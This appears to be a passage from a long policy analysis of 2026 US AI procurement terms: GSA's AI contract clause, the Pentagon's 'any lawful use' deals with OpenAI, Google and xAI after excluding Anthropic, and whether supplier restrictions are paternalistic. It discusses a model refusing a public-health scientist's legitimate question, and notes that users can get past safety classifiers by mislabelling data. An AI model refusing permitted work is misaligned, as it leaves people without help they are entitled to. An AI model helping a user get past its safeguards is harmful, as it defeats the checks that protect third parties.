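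CGP (2026), an industry coalition, wanted GSA to exempt AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. It also opposed a proposed ban on any component made or controlled by a non-American entity. Critics also attacked the unlimited licence and GSA's informal way of making rules, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA gave the critics until 3 April to comment and postponed the clause.

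On 17 June GSA published a new draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It removed both the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and the ban on refusals. The draft would allow the government to use a model only for the purposes and work described in the contract or order, and only with the features the supplier sells commercially. For example, an agency that ordered a model to summarise benefit claims would not be licensed to use it to trace the claimants through their phones.

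The June draft was a large retreat from the March draft, under which an agency could by default do anything legal with a model and had to negotiate any exceptions. Under the June draft, the agency had to say beforehand what it wanted the model for, and a supplier that disliked the purpose could decline the order. Anthropic had wanted roughly this freedom, and the Pentagon would not grant it.

PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still objected that the duties the draft passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know that the government is using it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the requirements would reach companies that had never signed a contract with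 the government.

#### The text in force

GSA issued the current clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which its buyers follow in place of the corresponding text in its published regulations. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June without mentioning a return of the March licence or the ban on refusals, so the narrower June terms probably survived. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and usually not when a contractor uses a chatbot internally.

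The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That provision mattered much more in March, when the clause gave the government a right to every lawful use and almost any usage restriction would have conflicted with it. The licence is now confined to the work in the order, so far fewer restrictions would conflict. For example, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would not conflict with an agency's order for Claude to draft letters.

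| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of use | "any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and work in the contract or order | Probably as in June |
| Refusals | The system "must not refuse" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies" | No ban | Probably no ban |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles; DEI named as a dogma | A plain duty to "ensure" both principles; DEI not named | "Reasonable efforts" towards accurate, objective answers; no ban on ideological judgments |
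| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | The same, but GSA must explain an adverse finding of bias | Covers bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | No more than 25 per cent of the affected order |

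### How GSA changed its neutrality terms

GSA's March draft was stricter on neutrality than the president's order in one respect, though GSA later gave way on this too. The draft forbade contractors to build ideological judgments into a system's output, but left out the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily discover. A developer therefore could not have relied on publishing its instructions. However, the draft only required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply.

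In June GSA removed that qualification, so contractors had to ensure that their models met the principles. The draft listed ways a model could become slanted, including through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, reference documents and system prompts. No supplier can guarantee that every answer from a language model will meet the principles, and a reseller has even less control. Pullin and colleagues warned that a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by citing its AI provider's ordinary commercial practice.

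They also advised contractors to record any cases where commercial models declined to answer questions relevant to the government. Their advice suggests that pressure against refusals remained after the ban on them was dropped. If a model declined to discuss crime rates among immigrants, an official could not cite the March language, but might well call the refusal ideological.

The June draft made enforcement fairer. An agency would have to give the supplier written notice of a violation and a chance to correct it before charging the supplier for removing the model, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suppliers would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets.

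GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections, and the neutrality principles were a major complaint (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also opposed the neutrality terms.

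In the final text, GSA dropped most references to the principles, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. In effect, it kept the truth-seeking principle but abandoned most of the neutrality principle. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). She said it showed how "unworkable" the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

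A contractor must still provide, on request, documents about how it tests for the principles, though the clause no longer lists them. The government may also still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought an administration with a political agenda could still pressure a supplier, but that the shorter text gave it fewer ways to do so.

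Anex-Ries's view seems right about the wording on content, but the broader right to suspend a model leaves more room for abuse because an agency no longer has to point to a performance problem. An official annoyed by one answer about an election could switch the model off the same day. But customers can usually stop using software whenever they like, and the limit on removal costs makes retaliation less expensive for the supplier, which would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order.

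The clause also now requires less than Executive Order 14319, which GSA cannot repeal. The order still directs agencies to require compliance with both principles in their contracts. An agency that orders through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality terms, and suppliers would then face the old requirement again, in a different version for each agency.

### Evidence of safe practice

The purchasing rules contain fewer requirements about how a developer runs its business safely. GSA's clause has some useful provisions, and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies copy them. A contractor that identifies a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful must tell the government within seven days, describing the change, its purpose and any harm the contractor has found. Zava points out that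 this isn't advance warning, because the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the change.

Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side. The agency gets at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. It can also run its own automated tests on the system exactly as its staff use it. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the agent's recorded actions and the sources it consulted. GSA warns that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

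These provisions address the D.C. Circuit's worry about what the next version of Claude might refuse. An agency that has both versions for a month can give them the same thousand tasks and compare the refusals. It may still miss some refusals, but it can keep using the old model while it looks for another supplier. Section 4713 also requires officials to rule out less intrusive measures, and a testing period is an obvious candidate.

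The protection has a gap when the contractor is a reseller. If the developer decides to retire a model, the reseller only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to obtain the replacement. An agency that buys Claude through another company's platform could have much less than a month to compare versions.

The federal government makes its main demand for safety practices outside the purchasing rules. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal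 controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord may affect purchasing later, because agencies could ask to see an auditor's report. For now, a company that misses the December deadline breaks a promise to the president but does not breach a contract. The list of companies is awkward for the Pentagon, which continues to exclude Anthropic as a security risk even though the White House has accepted safety commitments from the company.

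#### States and other countries

California has gone further towards making safety a condition of sale. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. He also told the state to make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk. A supplier that loses federal work for keeping a safeguard could therefore still sell to California, and the safeguard might help it do so.

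New York relies more on enforcement. In November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's Responsible AI Safety Education Act and other AI safety laws, Crowell & Moring reports. Such laws apply to developers whether or not they sell to the state.

Public bodies in the European Union can use voluntary model clauses, updated in March 2025, when they buy AI. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The clauses reward a supplier for making its product safe for the public body to use, but not for limiting what the public body may do with it.

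### Where the demands conflict

GSA's March draft contained a small contradiction. It barred systems from refusing lawful requests because of a supplier's policies, but it also required suppliers to report any change that weakened their guardrails. A supplier that turned off a classifier to comply with the ban would have had to notify the government within a week that its product had become less safe. The later versions removed the problem for civilian agencies by dropping the ban on refusals.

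The White House wants AI developers to show that they control their models, while Hegseth wants Pentagon suppliers to give up control over how the military uses their models. A company can do both if its safety work covers only what happens before delivery, such as testing a model and protecting its weights from theft. It will have more trouble if an auditor asks how it prevents misuse by customers. On the Pentagon's systems, a developer may have little except its contract to prevent misuse, and it gives that up by signing an "any lawful use" clause.

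Neutrality can also conflict with usefulness. The government may test a model for ideological content with benchmarks that it does not share beforehand, and a supplier that fails could lose the contract. The supplier's safest course is to train the model to avoid politics, but a model that does not answer questions about economists' views on tariffs is of little use to the Treasury and does not meet the president's demand for truthful answers. A supplier could reduce the risk of losing the contract by publishing its own political tests and asking the agency to agree to them in advance, though the agency does not have to accept them.

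If a developer that serves several governments adjusts a model to satisfy a Californian or European rule on bias, a federal agency may ask it to disclose the adjustment under Vought's guidance. The disclosure is harmless in itself, since many such adjustments would make a model more accurate, but an official looking for signs of ideology could start with the adjustments disclosed. A filter that helps the developer win a contract with California could therefore endanger a federal one. The developer could keep separate versions, but it would have to train, test and document each of them.

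Federal buyers disagree about the same supplier. On 27 October, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, GSA expanded its own agreement with the company. Agencies get 40 per cent off the price of using Claude, with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). A small firm that builds a document tool on Claude can now offer it to the Department of Veterans Affairs at a lower price, but has to rebuild it on another company's model to sell it to the Army.

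## What did other AI developers agree to?

The developers that replaced Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks all agreed to some version of "any lawful use". OpenAI also kept several limits, Google accepted weaker ones, and xAI appears to have published none. Most of the contract text is still secret, so any comparison relies on passages the companies released, leaks, and documents that journalists obtained by suing.

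Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025 on nearly equal terms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from those agreements. All four companies promised to brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy and predict how their products might go wrong. The Pentagon was therefore paying them for advice on how to use AI. Months later, it accused one of them of arrogance for insisting that it follow such advice.

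### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first of Anthropic's competitors to sign for classified work. A defence official confirmed the deal on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted "all lawful use" of its model, Grok, and did not respond to requests for comment. Hegseth could now point to a replacement when he gave Anthropic its deadline, although his officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

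xAI's other work suggests it has few reservations about military use. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI was the only leading developer to make a full bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI limited its part to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. Later Pentagon announcements name SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, because it now owns xAI, which has become SpaceXAI.

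### OpenAI's first wording

On 23 February, one of Axios' sources said that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI signed one four days later, on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

The next day OpenAI announced three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI also published part of the contract, which let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" with some conditions.

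The condition on weapons was narrower than the red line. The contract barred the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons by itself only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". American policy requires "human judgment" rather than manual control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the condition rarely applies.

On surveillance, the Pentagon promised to follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives. It also promised not to carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Under these terms, a unit could probably still have bought phone location and card payment data to look for a foreign group's sympathisers in an American city. Critics objected that a limit defined by existing law adds nothing to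 the law, which was nearly true of this first wording.

OpenAI's best answer was that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models would have to stay within the current standards even if the government later relaxed them. That would matter a great deal now that the White House has ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive. But the published text only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites the directive's January 2023 edition, but the text gives no date for the surveillance rules, and the phrase about human control seems to refer to whatever policy is in force at the time. Parts of the contract that OpenAI has not published may settle the point.

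### The surveillance amendment

OpenAI's staff protested against the deal, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman said the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. The first bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data it has bought.

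The second clause goes further than the law, which lets agencies buy such data. It would probably stop the unit in the example, because a request for profiles of people in an American city would be hard to call accidental. Within three days, therefore, the criticism that OpenAI's limits add nothing no longer applied to surveillance, though the weapons wording had not changed.

Lawyers still had doubts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Words such as "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the government calls incidental. A unit could search a foreign network's messages, keep whatever it found about Americans who had written to the network, and say it had never set out to monitor them. The first clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so it could be read as forbidding only what the law already forbids.

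OpenAI added the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement. This could be the broadest limit, but it is not in either published clause.

The terms also took time to settle. OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the revision on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). A day later Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy in the US, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". By September OpenAI was saying that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

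The amendment also makes the Pentagon's break with Anthropic harder to explain. Amodei told his staff that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If his account is right, the Pentagon accepted a limit on much the same practice from OpenAI within days of refusing one from Anthropic. It was evidently willing to accept some restriction on purchased data, perhaps because the word "deliberate" still allowed enough of what it wanted to do, or perhaps because it could not risk losing a second supplier in a week.

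### "Safety theater"

OpenAI mainly argued that it did not have to rely on the contract. It claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and does not install it on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. It operates its own classifiers and other safeguards and keeps "full discretion" over them. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances follow the work. OpenAI says these measures let it check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines.

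If that description is accurate, OpenAI has an advantage over Anthropic, which cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. An analyst who uploaded the phone records of a million Americans might set off one of OpenAI's classifiers.

In the memorandum that leaked on 4 March, Amodei estimated that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model has only the information its user gives it. It cannot determine whether an officer will check its answer before anyone fires, whether a set of phone records belongs to Americans, or how the government obtained them. A user may be able to get past a refusal just by mislabelling the data. He added that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier of this kind and seemed to see it as a way to placate unhappy employees.

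Altman replied indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, Nolan reported. This answered Amodei's remarks about Trump but not the technical argument. OpenAI's statement of 28 February, written before the leak, gives a better answer by saying that no layer of safeguards has to work alone. If a classifier cannot determine where a file came from, a cleared researcher can ask.

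Whether this is a good answer depends on what those employees may see and refuse, which is not public. The Intercept's copy of the 27 February contract provides for OpenAI engineers to help government staff set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a command is in an awkward position to police how the command uses it. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section.

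OpenAI was also too confident that cloud deployment rules out autonomous weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in the cloud, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon.

Amodei's criticism also applies to his own company, because a customer willing to lie to a classifier would presumably be willing to break a contract that nobody can monitor. Anthropic wanted a clearer prohibition than OpenAI's but had almost no way to detect violations, and OpenAI can probably detect more of them. Neither company has shown that its approach would stop the Pentagon from using its models in a prohibited way if the Pentagon were determined to do so.

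OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. It has not published the termination clause, and standard defence purchasing rules require a supplier to keep working during a dispute.

### The papers on "minimal refusal rates"

In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) raised a further doubt about OpenAI's safeguards. It described a contract document, released through a freedom of information lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI. OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase at the company's request. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

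The Intercept asked only for final documents, and the one it received isn't marked as a draft. But both parties deny the phrase, and an agency can easily release the wrong file. The 27 February contract has a section under the same heading, also blacked out, which could still impose a similar duty in different words.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean something milder, since an air force needs a model that will discuss airstrikes. Either way, the Pentagon was asking for more than an "any lawful use" clause provides by itself.

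### Google

Google signed a deal on 27 April allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended an existing contract but has not published the text. The known wording comes from The Information, a news site, which cited one unnamed source.

Google's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the models are not meant for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", and the Pentagon "should not" use them that way. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation. The qualification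 about oversight may also apply to both uses, in which case Google would be accepting domestic mass surveillance that has such oversight.

Another passage denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it decides its own. For example, if a filter blocked a lawful request to rank bombing targets, the Pentagon could require Google to change it. Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that gets in the way of a lawful purpose. The General Services Administration proposed something similar for civilian agencies in March but dropped it in June.

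A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the arrangement was "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The spokesperson said Google was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms, and that it shared the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson did not explain how Google would notice if the Pentagon departed from that consensus.

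Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cited. This was a firmer limit, because Google does not need to enforce conditions on the use of a product it does not build.

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. Google's contract came two months later and appears weaker on both surveillance and control of the safeguards. Either Google did not ask for OpenAI's terms, or the Pentagon no longer felt it had to offer them.

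### Cloud and chip companies

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. Some were still finalising their contracts. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) says the agreements are for "lawful operational use". Its list omits Oracle, which joined later that day. None of the five newcomers seems to have announced limits of its own.

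Michael said that relying on one partner had been "irresponsible" and that the Pentagon now had a variety of suppliers, including open-source ones. Buying from several suppliers is sensible, but it also makes it harder for any one of them to insist on a restriction. A developer of open models has even less control than Anthropic, since the Pentagon can run those models on its own machines without asking the developer for anything.

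### What employees did

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors sided with it. Before OpenAI made its own deal, its staff signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. Townhall put the number of signers from OpenAI and Google at almost 500, apparently for one such letter. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported that 37 employees of the two companies asked on 9 March to file a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The employees, who included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed in their personal capacities. They argued that the two prohibited uses were a proper concern, and that the government's punishment was arbitrary and would harm the whole industry. Altman also called the designation "a very bad decision", although OpenAI was the competitor with the most to gain from it.

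At Google, more than 100 employees urged Dean to refuse any military deal that crossed the same lines. On the day Google signed, more than 560 published a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. By early May, about 1,000 had signed, according to a Google researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Employees learned of the contract from the news. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent it, later left and described the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

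Google did not change its position in response, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A much larger protest in 2018 had helped persuade it not to continue with Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. This time Google could also say that its competitors had already signed. OpenAI did change its contract, but it faced anger from customers as well as staff.

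### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had shown the year before that a supplier can withdraw services from a military customer. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the Israeli defence ministry was using.

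Microsoft reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's files, and it began only after journalists had published the story. It could then act quickly because the services ran on its machines. OpenAI would be in a similar position with its cloud deployment, but Anthropic would not.

Microsoft stopped taking part in surveillance that its terms forbade, but the effect on the surveillance was probably small, because the customer could look for another supplier, much as the Pentagon did in February. The *Guardian*'s sources said the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

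### The terms compared

| Company | Terms | Limits kept | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (February, amended in March) | "all lawful purposes" | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with bought data; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Contract terms, partly tied to existing law; OpenAI's classifiers, cloud deployment and cleared staff |
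| Google (April) | "any lawful government purpose" | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" happen without human oversight | Probably nothing binding; Google adjusts its safeguards on request |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (February) | "all lawful use" | None published | None published |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection (May) | "lawful operational use" | None published | None published |
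| Oracle (May) | Not published | None published | None published |
| Anthropic (no agreement) | Refused "all lawful uses" | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Contract terms, plus whatever refusals training has built into Claude |

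## Is it paternalistic for a company to limit what an elected government does?

Critics made two moral complaints about Anthropic's refusal, often without distinguishing them. The charge of paternalism is that the company thought it understood the Pentagon's interests better than the Pentagon did. The democratic authority objection is that elected officials, not a company, should decide how a state uses lawful tools. A company could be guilty of one without the other. A parachute maker that refused to supply an air force that skipped safety checks might be paternalistic, but nobody would accuse it of taking a decision away from elected officials.

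### What paternalism means

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because you believe it will be good for them. By this definition, a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the riders themselves, but a speed limit outside a school isn't, because its purpose is to protect the children.

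The definition is harder to apply to companies and governments because they consist of many people. Grill (2018) points out in *Paternalism by and towards Groups* that members of a group may support the same action for different reasons, and takes this as some reason not to call whole actions paternalistic. One Anthropic employee might want a ban on autonomous weapons to protect American soldiers, and another might want it to protect foreign villagers. It is easier to say whether each reason is paternalistic than whether the ban is. In government, the officials who accept a risk are seldom the people who bear it.

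### Four restrictions tested

Developers train their models not to help anyone make biological weapons. This restricts customers without their consent, but it is not paternalistic, because its purpose is to protect the people a weapon would infect. That is true even if the customer is a government that sincerely believes it needs the weapon.

The ban on mass surveillance also protects third parties, the Americans whose records the model would search. A critic could call this "impure" paternalism, Dworkin's term for laws that restrain one group to protect another that has accepted the danger, such as a ban on manufacturing cigarettes to protect informed smokers. On this view, Americans accepted the surveillance through a Congress that did not restrict data purchases, so Anthropic is protecting them from their own choice. But informed smokers accept the danger for themselves, and Congress cannot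 give that kind of personal consent for someone whose phone records are in the data and who probably doesn't know they are there.

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is partly paternalistic. Amodei said Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. Concern for civilians is not paternalistic, but concern for the troops partly is, because the Pentagon is responsible for them and weighs dangers to them every day. A general might decide that using a drone that fails one time in fifty is still better than sending a pilot. A supplier that refuses to provide the drone because it considers that failure rate too high is substituting its own judgement for the buyer's about a risk to the buyer.

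This is a mild form of paternalism. Dworkin calls paternalism "weak" when it interferes only with means that would defeat a person's own ends. This case fits because both sides wanted weapons that hit the right target. "Soft" paternalism is milder still, and allows interference only to make sure that someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example, a passer-by may stop a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does, the passer-by must let him cross.

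By that standard, Anthropic was entitled to warn the Pentagon that Claude was unreliable and to offer joint research on the problem, and it did both. Once the Pentagon understood the warning, Anthropic could no longer justify the ban as being for the Pentagon's own good. It had to rely on its other reasons, such as the danger to civilians and its unwillingness to share responsibility for deaths its product caused.

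A brief to the D.C. Circuit by fourteen scholars, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), supported Anthropic for a different reason. The scholars oppose lethal autonomous weapons, even perfectly reliable ones. In Catholic teaching on just war, a person must judge whether an attack is proportionate and spares noncombatants, and pattern matching cannot replace that judgement. This objection is not about the Pentagon's own good, so it is not paternalistic. Amodei's technical objection is more paternalistic, although it sounds more deferential.

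Finally, suppose a scientist at a public health agency asks how a dangerous virus spreads, and the model refuses her as it would a stranger. The refusal is a mistake, because she is trying to protect the same people the developer wanted to protect from a weapon. But it is not paternalistic, because the developer meant to protect third parties rather than her. It would be paternalistic if the developer had trained the model to spare her distressing material or to stop her from misreading it.

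### Terms that a buyer can decline

Dworkin is unsure whether a father acts paternalistically if he doubts one child's financial sense and leaves money to a second child, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with that child's liberty. The Pentagon likewise had no claim to Claude beyond its contracts, and it could reject Anthropic's terms and buy another model. While it used Claude under terms that included the two bans, it also consented to them.

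So the bans were probably not paternalistic towards the Pentagon on Dworkin's definition, whatever Anthropic's motives. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to also include interference with someone's decision-making and acts that are merely contrary to their values or preferences. The child and the Pentagon might both have a complaint under that definition.

The complaint of paternalism does not fit well with the Pentagon's account of what it wanted. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the bans prevented nothing that the Pentagon wanted to do, though it could still resent being restricted.

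Consent also requires knowing what the restrictions are. An official can read a ban in a contract and reject it, but may not discover a refusal trained into the model until halfway through a task. Undisclosed trained refusals are therefore more open to the charge of paternalism than written terms are, although the Pentagon's ultimatum was about written terms.

### The democratic authority objection

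This objection applies whatever Anthropic's motives, even if the company cared only about third parties. Hegseth argued that military decisions do not belong to "unelected tech executives". The analyst Ben Thompson, who does not want the government to destroy Anthropic, makes the argument more carefully in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He asks what standard should determine the permitted uses of AI, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Voters can remove a president whose decisions they dislike, but not Amodei. Thompson shares the worry about AI surveillance but thinks the remedy is new laws and stronger oversight.

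Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, argued in remarks quoted by Thompson that even harmless-sounding bans involve policy decisions. If a contract allows autonomous systems only for defence, somebody must decide whether that covers protecting a ship during an attack, or stationing an aircraft carrier off a country that regards it as a threat. If the supplier's interpretation counts, the supplier has some say in foreign policy. Luckey has a commercial interest in the Pentagon's freedom to use such systems, but he is right that these are political questions.

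The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objected mainly to conditions on a system already in use. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that control of operations cannot rest with "a private permission structure". Her colleague Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that benefits from being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

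The problem is much more serious when the government depends on the company. An army with hundreds of bootmakers to choose from can ignore one's objections, but only a few companies build leading AI models, and replacing one inside classified systems takes months. In an emergency, a lawful operation might depend on the consciences of a few executives, who may change their minds or lose their jobs. Anthropic and the Pentagon gave starkly different accounts of a conversation they had about a hypothetical nuclear attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). If the two sides cannot agree on what they said in a meeting, they should not have to settle during a real attack whether the military may use the model.

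Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson also argues that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it and claims independence. In his view, Anthropic would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy it or remove Amodei.

Wiblin (2026) replies that Thompson moves from predicting how powerful governments behave to accepting that behavior. He adds that a government with this fear would deal with the whole industry instead of singling out one company, since offering the government looser terms hardly makes a competitor safer. Both replies seem right. Thompson's fear is a good reason to regulate every developer, but it does little to explain the Pentagon's treatment of this company.

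### Replies to the objection

Companies normally decide which work to accept. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), which is sceptical of both sides, describes the underlying dispute as ordinary market bargaining, in which a company decides whether to meet the Pentagon's requirements and the Pentagon decides whose product to buy. Wiblin argues that the freedom to refuse a government's work without facing ruin is part of what makes a country democratic.

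Thayer does not deny that freedom, so the disagreement is about a supplier that keeps working with the government but sets conditions. Both bans were there from the beginning, and the Pentagon asked to change the terms. His argument would be strong if Anthropic had instead waited until the military depended on Claude and then announced new bans. One voter in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) complained that Anthropic had accepted $200 million and could not "say afterwards" how the government should use its technology, but Anthropic had stated its limits beforehand.

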